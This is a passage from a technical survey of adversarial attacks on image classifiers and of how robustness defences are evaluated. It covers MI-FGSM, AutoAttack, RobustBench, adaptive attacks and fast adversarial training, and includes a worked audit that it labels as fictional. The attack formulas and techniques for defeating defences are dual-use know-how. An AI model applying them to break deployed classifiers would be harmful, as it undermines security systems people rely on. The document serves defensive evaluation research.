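Tramèr and colleagues then published the model, which allowed other teams to attack it directly, and most of the final submissions built on it. The winning defence, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), used a network trained to remove perturbations before classification. The defence averaged the logits of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained, and scored 95.3% in a field of 107 teams. The second-placed team randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2,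 and scored 92.4%.

Accuracy varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy perturbed images at random before passing them to the same Inception ResNet v2. Its accuracy was at least 53.6% against every submitted attack.

### Momentum makes iterative attacks transfer

Until then, iterative attacks had transferred worse than single-step ones because iterative attacks tend to overfit the source model. Their weaker transfer made ensemble-trained models look more robust than they were.

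Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed this with the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It keeps a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here T is the number of steps and μ controls how much of the previous total remains at each step. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating. The attack reduces to BIM with steps of ε/T when μ = 0, and to FGSM when T = 1. Dong and colleagues found that examples transferred best with μ = 1, which adds up all the gradients.

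If the scaled gradient of one pixel is +3, −1 and −1 over three steps, BIM moves the pixel up once and down twice, leaving it one step below its original value. MI-FGSM uses the running totals, which are +3, +2 and +1, so it moves the pixel up three times. With MI-FGSM, a brief reversal of the gradient, which may reflect only a quirk of the source model, doesn't undo the earlier steps.

Dong and colleagues attacked the three ensemble-trained models at ε = 16, using 1,000 images that every model in the study classified correctly. Each cell shows the success rate with the best of four undefended sources, then with six sources whose logits they averaged:

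| Attack | Inception v3, ens3 | Inception v3, ens4 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.6% → 15.4% | 13.2% → 15.0% | 7.5% → 6.4% |
| BIM | 9.3% → 18.6% | 8.9% → 18.7% | 6.2% → 9.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 26.1% → 37.6% | 21.7% → 40.3% | 15.7% → 23.3% |

Combining sources hardly helped FGSM, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that attacking three sources together was no better than attacking them separately. It helped the iterative attacks much more, though part of this gain may come from other changes, since the six sources always included the other two ensemble-trained models and the iterative attacks took 20 steps instead of 10.

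The method won both attack tracks of the competition. The untargeted entry used eight source models, including all three ensemble-trained ones, so it was partly a white-box attack on any defence built from them. The ensemble-trained models had been the leading defence, but within a year of their release researchers were using them to show that a new attack worked.

### Transfer testing in 2025 and 2026

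Later attacks transfer far better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred of them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. Most of the untargeted attacks used a ResNet-50 as the source, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative methods. The ensemble-trained Inception models are no longer among the targets, but the denoiser that won in 2017 is, along with a model that Wong and colleagues trained on single-step examples:

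| Attack | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | 2017 denoiser | Wong and colleagues' model | Mean of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 5.9% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 17.9% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| DIM | 71.0% | 27.5% | 42.0% | 41.4% | 45.6% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 47.6% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 60.9% | 90.4% |

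The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact view of it. MEF uses gradients from around the current image to search for regions where the loss is high and flat. OPS, from 2025, combines many image transformations with random perturbations. The means in the table leave out the source model. The benchmark's own averages include it, which inflates the results of attacks that fit the source closely. BIM's average, for example, is 27.7% with the source model and 21.7% without it.

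FGSM still beat plain BIM on all 12 targets, but MI-FGSM beat FGSM on 11 of them. FGSM therefore remains a reasonable quick check, but a low success rate for transferred FGSM examples is now weak evidence that a defence works. On the denoiser, FGSM had a success rate of only 8.8%, while OPS reached 98.1%.

The success rates for Wong and colleagues' model count every misclassification, including images that the model gets wrong without an attack. Such images probably make up most of the nearly 40% on which even the weakest attacks "succeed". If so, FGSM and MI-FGSM add almost nothing to the model's clean error, and OPS adds about 20 percentage points. Reporting the clean error, or testing only on images that the model classifies correctly, as Dong and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

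Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did no better than older baselines, which they blame on unfair comparisons. Many recent attacks average gradients over several copies of an image, so ten steps can require computing far more than ten gradients, and a fair comparison has to report how many. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing, because attackers usually have to submit files. PNG is safer because JPG compression changes pixel values, which can weaken the perturbation or push it past ε.

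Testing a defence only with examples from undefended source models can make it look too good. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) modelled the choice of attack as a game and compared attackers limited to undefended sources with attackers who could also use defended ones. Adding defended sources multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 (an increase of 12.58 points) and by 2.15 on ImageNet (4.22 points).

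Changing the source model also mattered in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The most successful untargeted attack on Wong and colleagues' model, with a success rate of 70.8%, first fine-tunes the source so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely. A tester should therefore include at least one defended source, preferably trained with the same method as the target, because an attacker may know how the defence works without having its parameters.

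## From an attack result to a robustness claim

If FGSM finds an input within the budget that the model misclassifies, the model isn't robust on that image. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example. Accuracy under an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

This makes single-step attacks useful for refuting claims. Suppose a developer claims 70% robust accuracy, and R+FGSM reduces accuracy to 50% on the same test images. The attack has shown that the claim is false, using one gradient per image. If accuracy had stayed at 75%, the tester would have learned little, because many models resist single-step attacks but fail completely against multi-step ones.

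Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that provable lower bounds are often far too low unless the training was designed for them. Occasionally the lower bound is close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model trained for provable robustness at ε = 0.3. The proof guaranteed 93.32% accuracy and the attacks reduced it to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those figures. Most models have no useful lower bound, so the strength of a robustness claim about them depends on how well attacks have tested it.

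A claim also needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without one a claim is either impossible to test or trivially false. They also expect attackers to stay within the stated limits, so adversarial examples under a different norm don't refute a claim about ℓ∞ perturbations, though they may show that the defence has little practical value.

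### The same models under FGSM and PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8 pixel levels. The transferred examples in the table are FGSM examples computed on a separate copy of the network that had no adversarial training. All figures are accuracies:

| Trained on | Clean | FGSM | R+FGSM | Transferred FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
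|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 53.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 85.6% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained network looks 39 points more robust than the PGD-trained one. Under seven-step PGD, the ranking reverses and the FGSM-trained network has no robustness. A smaller network trained on FGSM showed the same pattern, with 90.9% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

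R+FGSM lowered the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by only 0.1 points here, although the random step exposed much of the gradient masking in the ImageNet models of Tramèr and colleagues. The size of the step may explain the difference. Mądry and colleagues describe it only as small, and R+FGSM with a small α is nearly the same attack as FGSM. A model that passes both attacks may still fail on every image under another attack.

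Two other single-step results did suggest a problem with the FGSM-trained network. It was more accurate under attack than on clean images, and transferred examples lowered its accuracy by 41 points more than its own FGSM examples did. The transfer test isn't conclusive alone, because transferred examples also lowered the undefended network's accuracy more than its own examples did. For the PGD-trained network, R+FGSM was weaker than FGSM, as expected when the loss is close to linear.

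### Starting with cheap attacks

A sensible order of tests runs from the least demanding attacks to the most demanding: single-step attacks, PGD with many steps and restarts, AutoAttack, and finally an attack designed for the defence. A tester who only wants to check a specific claim can stop as soon as one attack refutes it, but measuring robustness requires all four.

Single-step attacks reveal undefended models and gross errors in the test code, such as a perturbation budget set on the wrong pixel scale. Carlini and colleagues accept FGSM as one part of an evaluation but say it should never be the only attack. They also warn against testing only with the attack that the defence used in training, even if it seems to be the strongest available.

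Unlike a single-step attack, PGD can correct a bad first step. Carlini and colleagues say that at ε = 8/255 it generally converges within 100 or 1,000 steps with a step size of one pixel level, though they cite a case that needed a million steps. To test for convergence, they recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They also recommend at least ten random starting points.

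More steps don't make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with several step sizes and found that the loss usually stopped rising early, often well below what a better schedule reached. The best step size also differed between models. A tester who uses ordinary PGD should therefore try several sizes, such as ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε from their comparison.

### What AutoAttack adds

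AutoAttack removes most of these choices. Croce and Hein designed it because even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues sometimes evaluated their defences badly. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
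4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε. It also uses momentum, adding a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one. After 22 of the 100 steps, and then at shorter intervals, it checks its progress. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size, Auto-PGD halves the step and returns to the best point so far. This lets it explore the box with long steps before refining the result with shorter ones. Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy on 43 models by 0.8 to 1.9 points more than the most consistently strong version of PGD did, depending on the loss.

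The variety of attacks matters more than this gain. On at least one model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the strongest of the four attacks did. For the other attacks, the largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds, so one failed attack has little effect on the result.

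AutoAttack uses 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries on an image that withstands every attack. It needs less computation for other images, because it skips the remaining attacks once one succeeds.

### Published results before and after stronger tests

Some robustness claims have been refuted without a new attack. An early adversarial training paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) tested its models only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this can't be real robustness, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey one. The reported accuracy was high because FGSM fails as an attack at such a large budget.

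Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. *Auto-ART* misstates these findings, saying that the original papers overestimated accuracy by more than 10 points in most cases.

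The table compares the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues with four defences that did much worse than reported. One is feature scattering, which Gomes also tested. Another, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The softmax defence replaces the usual training loss and is used here without adversarial training. Kernelised manifold mapping was tested on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and the others on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

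| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Softmax replacement | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
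| Kernelised manifold mapping | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Croce and Hein don't list the attacks behind each original figure, but they say most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it such as FGSM. For feature scattering, even Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy above the reported figure, so the original test was at least as strong. Changing the loss and targeting specific classes lowered accuracy by another 27 points.

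Targets account for a large part of that drop. Untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR and five restarts left feature scattering at 48.96% accuracy, compared with 37.29% for the attack with nine targets. On the models of Sriramanan and colleagues, replacing restarts with targets had changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Testers can't know in advance whether targets will make a difference on their model, so they have good reason to run both attacks.

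### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Against the k-winners-take-all defence, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than every gradient-based attack, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

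An adaptive attack is one that the tester changes to suit the defence. Rerunning one attack with more restarts is a very simple example, but most adaptive attacks require studying the defence first. If the defence cleans up the image with a step that has no useful gradient, the tester can run that step normally but compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. If the defence rejects suspicious inputs, the tester can perturb the image so that its internal features match those of an ordinary image from another class, which makes it look normal to the detector.

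The loss also has to be consistent, which *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* defines to mean that higher values indicate a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can return an image that doesn't fool the defence, so adding steps or restarts won't fix this.

Its thirteen case studies show how easily adaptive testing can go wrong. Almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The original papers had tested most of the thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, yet stronger attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Some of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the original ones, and often little more than gradient descent on a better loss.

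"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences it tested. High robust accuracy under AutoAttack therefore means only that a good general-purpose attack failed, although low robust accuracy proves that the model is vulnerable. A paper's claim to have used an adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness unless the paper explains which part of the defence the attack targets and why.

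Adaptive testing also matters for defences that include adversarial training. Many of the combined defences in the case studies were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training didn't reliably find adversarial examples. A comparison with plain adversarial training on the same network would reveal this.

### RobustBench and its critics

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the test themselves rather than rely on developers' numbers. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy any known attack has reached. RobustBench is still the usual reference in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes AutoAttack as its standard tool.

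The leaderboard is reliable partly because it excludes models that are difficult to evaluate. Croce and colleagues accept only models that generally have nonzero gradients, contain no randomness, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model more robust. An excluded defence can still be robust, but its designers have to show this with their own adaptive attacks.

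*VanillaBench* criticises RobustBench for listing only robust models. Without ordinary models for comparison, readers can't see how much clean accuracy is lost with a defence. The newest robust models come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, but *VanillaBench* still finds a substantial gap, especially on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

Other researchers question whether AutoAttack is strong enough. *Auto-ART* cites an attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets cases where one term of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the attack in a poor direction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack using a standard optimiser and no restarts matched AutoAttack. AutoAttack's scores are still valid upper bounds, but some are probably too high. Croce and colleagues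 said they would switch to another parameter-free attack if it was consistently stronger and needed a similar amount of computation.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) tests attacks with AttackBench, a framework that gives every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes and compares its result with the best that any tested attack achieved. The equal budget makes it harder for a new attack to look strong by using more compute, but the best known result may still be far from the true optimum.

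Papers that report AutoAttack results don't always run the standard version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the images. It notes that its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is small for most purposes, but the top two CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard in 2021 were only 0.7 points apart. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which is enough to detect a broken defence but not to rank two similar ones, because the sampling error is about ±3 points for accuracies near 50%.

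A good RobustBench score also applies only to the perturbations that the leaderboard tests. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Judged by their worst results across all attacks and strengths, the models did worse than random guessing. Robustness at ε = 8/255 doesn't imply robustness to larger perturbations or other kinds of perturbation.

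### A worked audit

This example is fictional. A company claims that its image classifier has 78% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, based on FGSM. An auditor tests the model on 1,000 images:

| Attack | Accuracy | Gradients of the target per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 1 |
| R+FGSM, α = ε/2 | 52% | 1 |
| PGD-10, starting at the clean image | 55% | 10 |
| FGSM examples transferred from another model | 49% | 0 |
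| PGD-50-10 | 31% | 500 |

R+FGSM uses the same amount of compute as FGSM but fools the model on 260 more images. The auditor finds a difference of only 60 images on an undefended model with the same architecture, so the defended model's gradient at the clean image is probably misleading. The 78% claim is false whatever the reason for the difference.

PGD-10 computes ten gradients and still does slightly worse than R+FGSM. It may have followed the misleading gradient at the clean image and failed to recover, or its step size may be wrong. The difference is only 30 images, so the auditor counts the images on which only one of the two attacks succeeds. With 65 for R+FGSM and 35 for PGD-10, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but with 165 and 135 the evidence against chance would be weak.

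The transferred examples fool the target model on more images than PGD-10 does, without using the target's gradient. PGD-10 therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 60 images, but the total number it missed is unknown.

PGD-50-10 lowers accuracy by another 24 points, so PGD-10 was far from converged. The two runs differ in steps, restarts and starting point, and a run with 50 steps and one random start would help separate their effects. PGD-50-10 is now stronger than the transferred attack, as expected, but this doesn't show that it has converged, so the auditor should still double the steps.

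Worst-case accuracy on these images is at most 31%, and combining the attacks may lower this bound. PGD-50-10 left 310 images correctly classified. If transferred examples fool the model on 18 of them and R+FGSM on another 6, the model classifies only 286 images correctly under every attack, and the bound falls to 28.6%. Averaging the five accuracies would give 53%, which doesn't measure the worst case because an attacker can choose the attack that works. Croce and colleagues note that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for averaging like this.

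The bound of 28.6% is exact for the 1,000 images, but the company's claim is about images in general. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.31 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±3 points. With 10,000 images, the margin would be about ±0.9 points. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the attack's success rate, but it doesn't help find adversarial examples that the attack misses.

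The auditor can report that the claim of 78% is false and that accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation is probably no higher than about 32%, allowing for sampling error on the combined result. The audit gives no evidence that accuracy is at least 28%, or even above zero. To find out more, the auditor would need to run AutoAttack and then an attack designed for this model.

### Whether to report single-step results at all

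The best reason to use single-step attacks is their speed. On hardware that computes 5,000 gradients per second, testing 10,000 images takes 2 seconds with FGSM and about 17 minutes with PGD-50-10. A team can therefore run FGSM and R+FGSM after every change to its code and save the full evaluation for new versions of the model.

In such regression tests, a sudden fall in FGSM accuracy may mean that the model has lost robustness, and a sudden rise may mean that someone broke the gradient computation. Testing on stored adversarial examples from other models takes even less compute, because it needs only a forward pass.

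Single-step attacks are also useful for monitoring training, but only alongside a multi-step attack. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues would have seemed to be doing extremely well if judged only by its FGSM accuracy. Running a few steps of PGD on a small batch at regular intervals takes little compute and would have shown that the network had no robustness.

The argument against reporting single-step results is that readers may mistake them for evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM was designed to show that networks are close to linear, and was never meant as a strong test. They also advise against large tables of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence. In such a table, the FGSM row usually contains the highest accuracy, which is the figure most likely to be quoted in an abstract or on a product page.

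Single-step results should stay out of headlines but remain in the evaluation. A large gap between a model's accuracy under FGSM and under R+FGSM is a sign that its gradients may be misleading, which a single AutoAttack score doesn't show. The single-step results belong beside PGD results on the same images, in a section on how the tester checked the attacks. If there is room for only one number, it should be the lowest accuracy after combining all attacks.

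### What a report must state

*RoBIC* (2021), which presents another robustness benchmark, observes that papers rarely give the attack parameters, although the strength of an attack depends heavily on them. A reader can judge and repeat an evaluation if the report includes:

- The threat model: the norm, ε and its pixel scale, and what the attacker knows.
- Clean accuracy, the number of test images and how the tester chose them.
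- The settings of every attack: loss, target classes, steps, step size, restarts, α for R+FGSM and the source models for transferred examples.
- Whether more steps or restarts changed the result.
- Any changes to the standard version of AutoAttack, and any warnings it printed.
- What the adaptive attack changed, and which part of the defence it targeted.
- Accuracy after combining all attacks image by image, described as an upper bound and given with its sampling error.
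- Where to find the code and the exact model weights that the tester used.

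## Training a model on random-start single-step attacks

Training on R+FGSM examples can still leave a model vulnerable to multi-step attacks, even though R+FGSM avoids the misleading gradient that FGSM training can leave at the clean image. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on R+FGSM examples from MNIST for 100 passes through the data. The network classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 18.0%.

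Wong and colleagues got much better results by changing where the attack starts and how far it steps. They took the idea from a method called free adversarial training.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, set out to remove the cost of the attack. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also return the gradient for the input, so one pass can update both. Their method works like this:

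1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the input.
3. Update the weights, move δ by ε along the sign of the input gradient, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then go on to the next batch without resetting δ.

Dividing the number of passes through the data by m keeps the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, a budget of 200 passes therefore covers the data only 25 times.

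On CIFAR-10, training a wide residual network with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for training on seven-step PGD. The m = 8 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts was 46.33%, slightly above the PGD-trained network's 45.53%. Robust accuracy was only 33.41% with m = 2, while clean accuracy fell from 91.45% with m = 2 to 83.94% with m = 10.

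When training reaches a new batch, the method starts from the δ left over from the previous batch, which contained different images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why this should be a good starting point. They guessed that the benefit came from starting with a nonzero δ, in which case a random start would work too and repeating batches would be unnecessary.

### The FGSM-RS algorithm

One training update with FGSM-RS looks like this:

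```
fgsm_rs_update(model, x, y, eps, alpha):
    delta = uniform random number in [-eps, eps], for every entry of x
    g     = gradient of loss(model(x + delta), y) with respect to delta
    delta = clip(delta + alpha * sign(g), -eps, eps)
    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x
    update the weights using the gradient of loss(model(x + delta), y)
```

The published algorithm leaves out the second clip, the one that keeps pixel values valid. Wong and colleagues recommend α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 when ε = 8/255.

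Suppose the gradient of a pixel is positive. With α = 1.25ε, the pixel has a 62.5% chance of reaching the upper edge of the box, which happens if its random start is above −0.25ε. Otherwise it is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0.25ε and ε. If the loss is linear, the expected gain per unit of gradient is α − α²/(4ε), which at this step size is 86% of FGSM's gain. R+FGSM with its budget split equally achieves 50%.

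The two attacks differ in the random start and in the length of the gradient step. To separate the effects, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST models at ε = 0.3 with every combination, using ten random seeds for each:

| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform in ±0.30 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
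| Uniform in ±0.30 (FGSM-RS) | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The uniform start made the biggest difference. The longer step helped only when combined with the uniform start. The longer step on its own seems to have lowered accuracy, but the results vary too much between seeds to be sure.

The standard deviation for R+FGSM is larger than the mean, so some runs must have done well while others ended with almost no robustness. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues measured is well within this range. A single run of R+FGSM training is therefore weak evidence about the method, and a good result from one seed may not recur with another.

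The appendix that describes this experiment gives the R+FGSM start as ε/2 times a normal random number, omitting the sign function in the original definition. This is probably a mistake, because the appendix also describes the start as lying on the surface of a hypercube, which is true only with the sign function. Using the printed formula produces a different attack, in which the random step alone changes about 5% of the pixels by more than ε.

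### Results on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues combined FGSM-RS with two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. One raises the learning rate steadily and then lowers it again, which reduces the number of passes needed. The other, mixed precision, does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 30 passes on one graphics card and tested it with PGD-50-10 at ε = 8/255. The results for their single-step variants are averages over three seeds:

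| Start | Gradient step | Clean | PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Zero, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| Uniform random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Uniform random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Uniform random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
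| Uniform random, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |

The guess about free training was right, at least for this network. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked nearly as well as a random start, and starting from zero led to catastrophic overfitting.

A random start alone doesn't prevent the collapse. At a step size of 16/255, which is 2ε, the clip leaves every pixel on the edge of the box, and the model again had no robustness. In a finer search, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 but was 0% for steps larger than 11/255, so the recommended setting is very close to one that fails completely.

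Clean accuracy does not reveal this collapse. The two collapsed models had clean accuracies of 85.18% and 86.05%, as good as those of the robust models. Stopping training before the collapse preserved some robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 14 to 15 points.

### An exact check on MNIST

A model trained on a weak attack may be hiding its weaknesses from PGD too, so Wong and colleagues also measured robustness exactly. They used mixed-integer linear programming, a method that can determine whether any allowed perturbation fools a small network. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with FGSM-RS and with 40-step PGD:

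| Training attack | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| FGSM-RS | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD overestimated the robustness of both models by less than a point, so neither was masking its gradients to any important degree. The exact check is much stronger evidence of this than another attack would be, but it covers only a third of the budget used in training, because the computation at ε = 0.3 would have taken too long. It is also limited to small networks on an easy dataset.

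### Training times on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on four graphics cards and compared FGSM-RS with free training. They also shrank the images in the early part of FGSM-RS training, which made those passes faster:

| Method | ε | Clean | PGD-50-10 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
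| FGSM-RS | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

FGSM-RS was about as robust as free training and took less than a quarter of the time, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower. Part of the time saving comes from the training recipe rather than the attack. With mixed precision alone, free training would have taken 38.8 hours. When Wong and colleagues ran free training with the full recipe and the same amount of computation as FGSM-RS, it reached at most 27.81% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255.

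The random start may have contributed nothing to these ImageNet results. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained models using the same recipe with and without it. Plain FGSM reached 42.1% at ε = 2/255 and 30.6% at 4/255, compared with 41.1% and 27.8% for FGSM-RS. They didn't repeat the runs with other seeds, so plain FGSM's small advantage may be chance, but plain FGSM clearly didn't collapse at these budgets.

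### Does it match PGD training?

Wong and colleagues claim that FGSM-RS training is as effective as PGD training. Its 46.06% on CIFAR-10 does match the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues published for a PGD-trained model, but the two results differ in more than the training attack. The older model was a different, larger network, trained for 205 passes without the fast recipe, and its 45.80% came from a weaker test, with 20 steps and no restarts.

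Wong and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which they trained the same network on seven-step PGD with the fast recipe. It reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD-50-10, 4.6 points more than FGSM-RS. Its clean accuracy was 82.46%, about a point lower, and training took 68.8 minutes instead of about 12.

The recipe therefore helped PGD training at least as much as it helped the single-step method. One possible reason is that a short schedule avoids some robust overfitting, a separate problem in which robust accuracy on test images tends to fall towards the end of long adversarial training.

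Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar gap with five seeds per method:

| Training attack | Gradients per update | Clean | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 84.32% | 45.10 ± 0.56% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 82.15% | 48.43 ± 0.40% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 81.88% | 50.04 ± 0.79% |

PGD-2, an important baseline, takes two steps of ε/2 from the clean image. It needs only one more gradient computation per update than FGSM-RS, yet it closes about two thirds of the gap to PGD-10. This result depends on the step size. Adding a random start while keeping steps of ε/2 lowered accuracy to 45.06%, and increasing the steps to ε with the random start brought it back up to 48.07%.

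FGSM-RS trains faster than PGD when the target is modest, having reached 45% robust accuracy in about a third of the time. Training on multi-step attacks is still the better choice for a team that wants the most robust model for a given network.

PGD seems to measure these models' robustness correctly on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced the FGSM-RS model's accuracy to 42.80%, 2.3 points below its accuracy under PGD, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that a drop of 2 to 3 points is normal for adversarially trained models.

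Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, got much worse results on other data. They used FGSM-RS at ε = 4/255 to train small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Accuracy averaged 58% under 50-step PGD but only 2% under SPSA, the gradient-free attack. Training had masked the models' gradients so well that even a multi-step attack failed. On MNIST, the lower of the two accuracies averaged 46%, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs.

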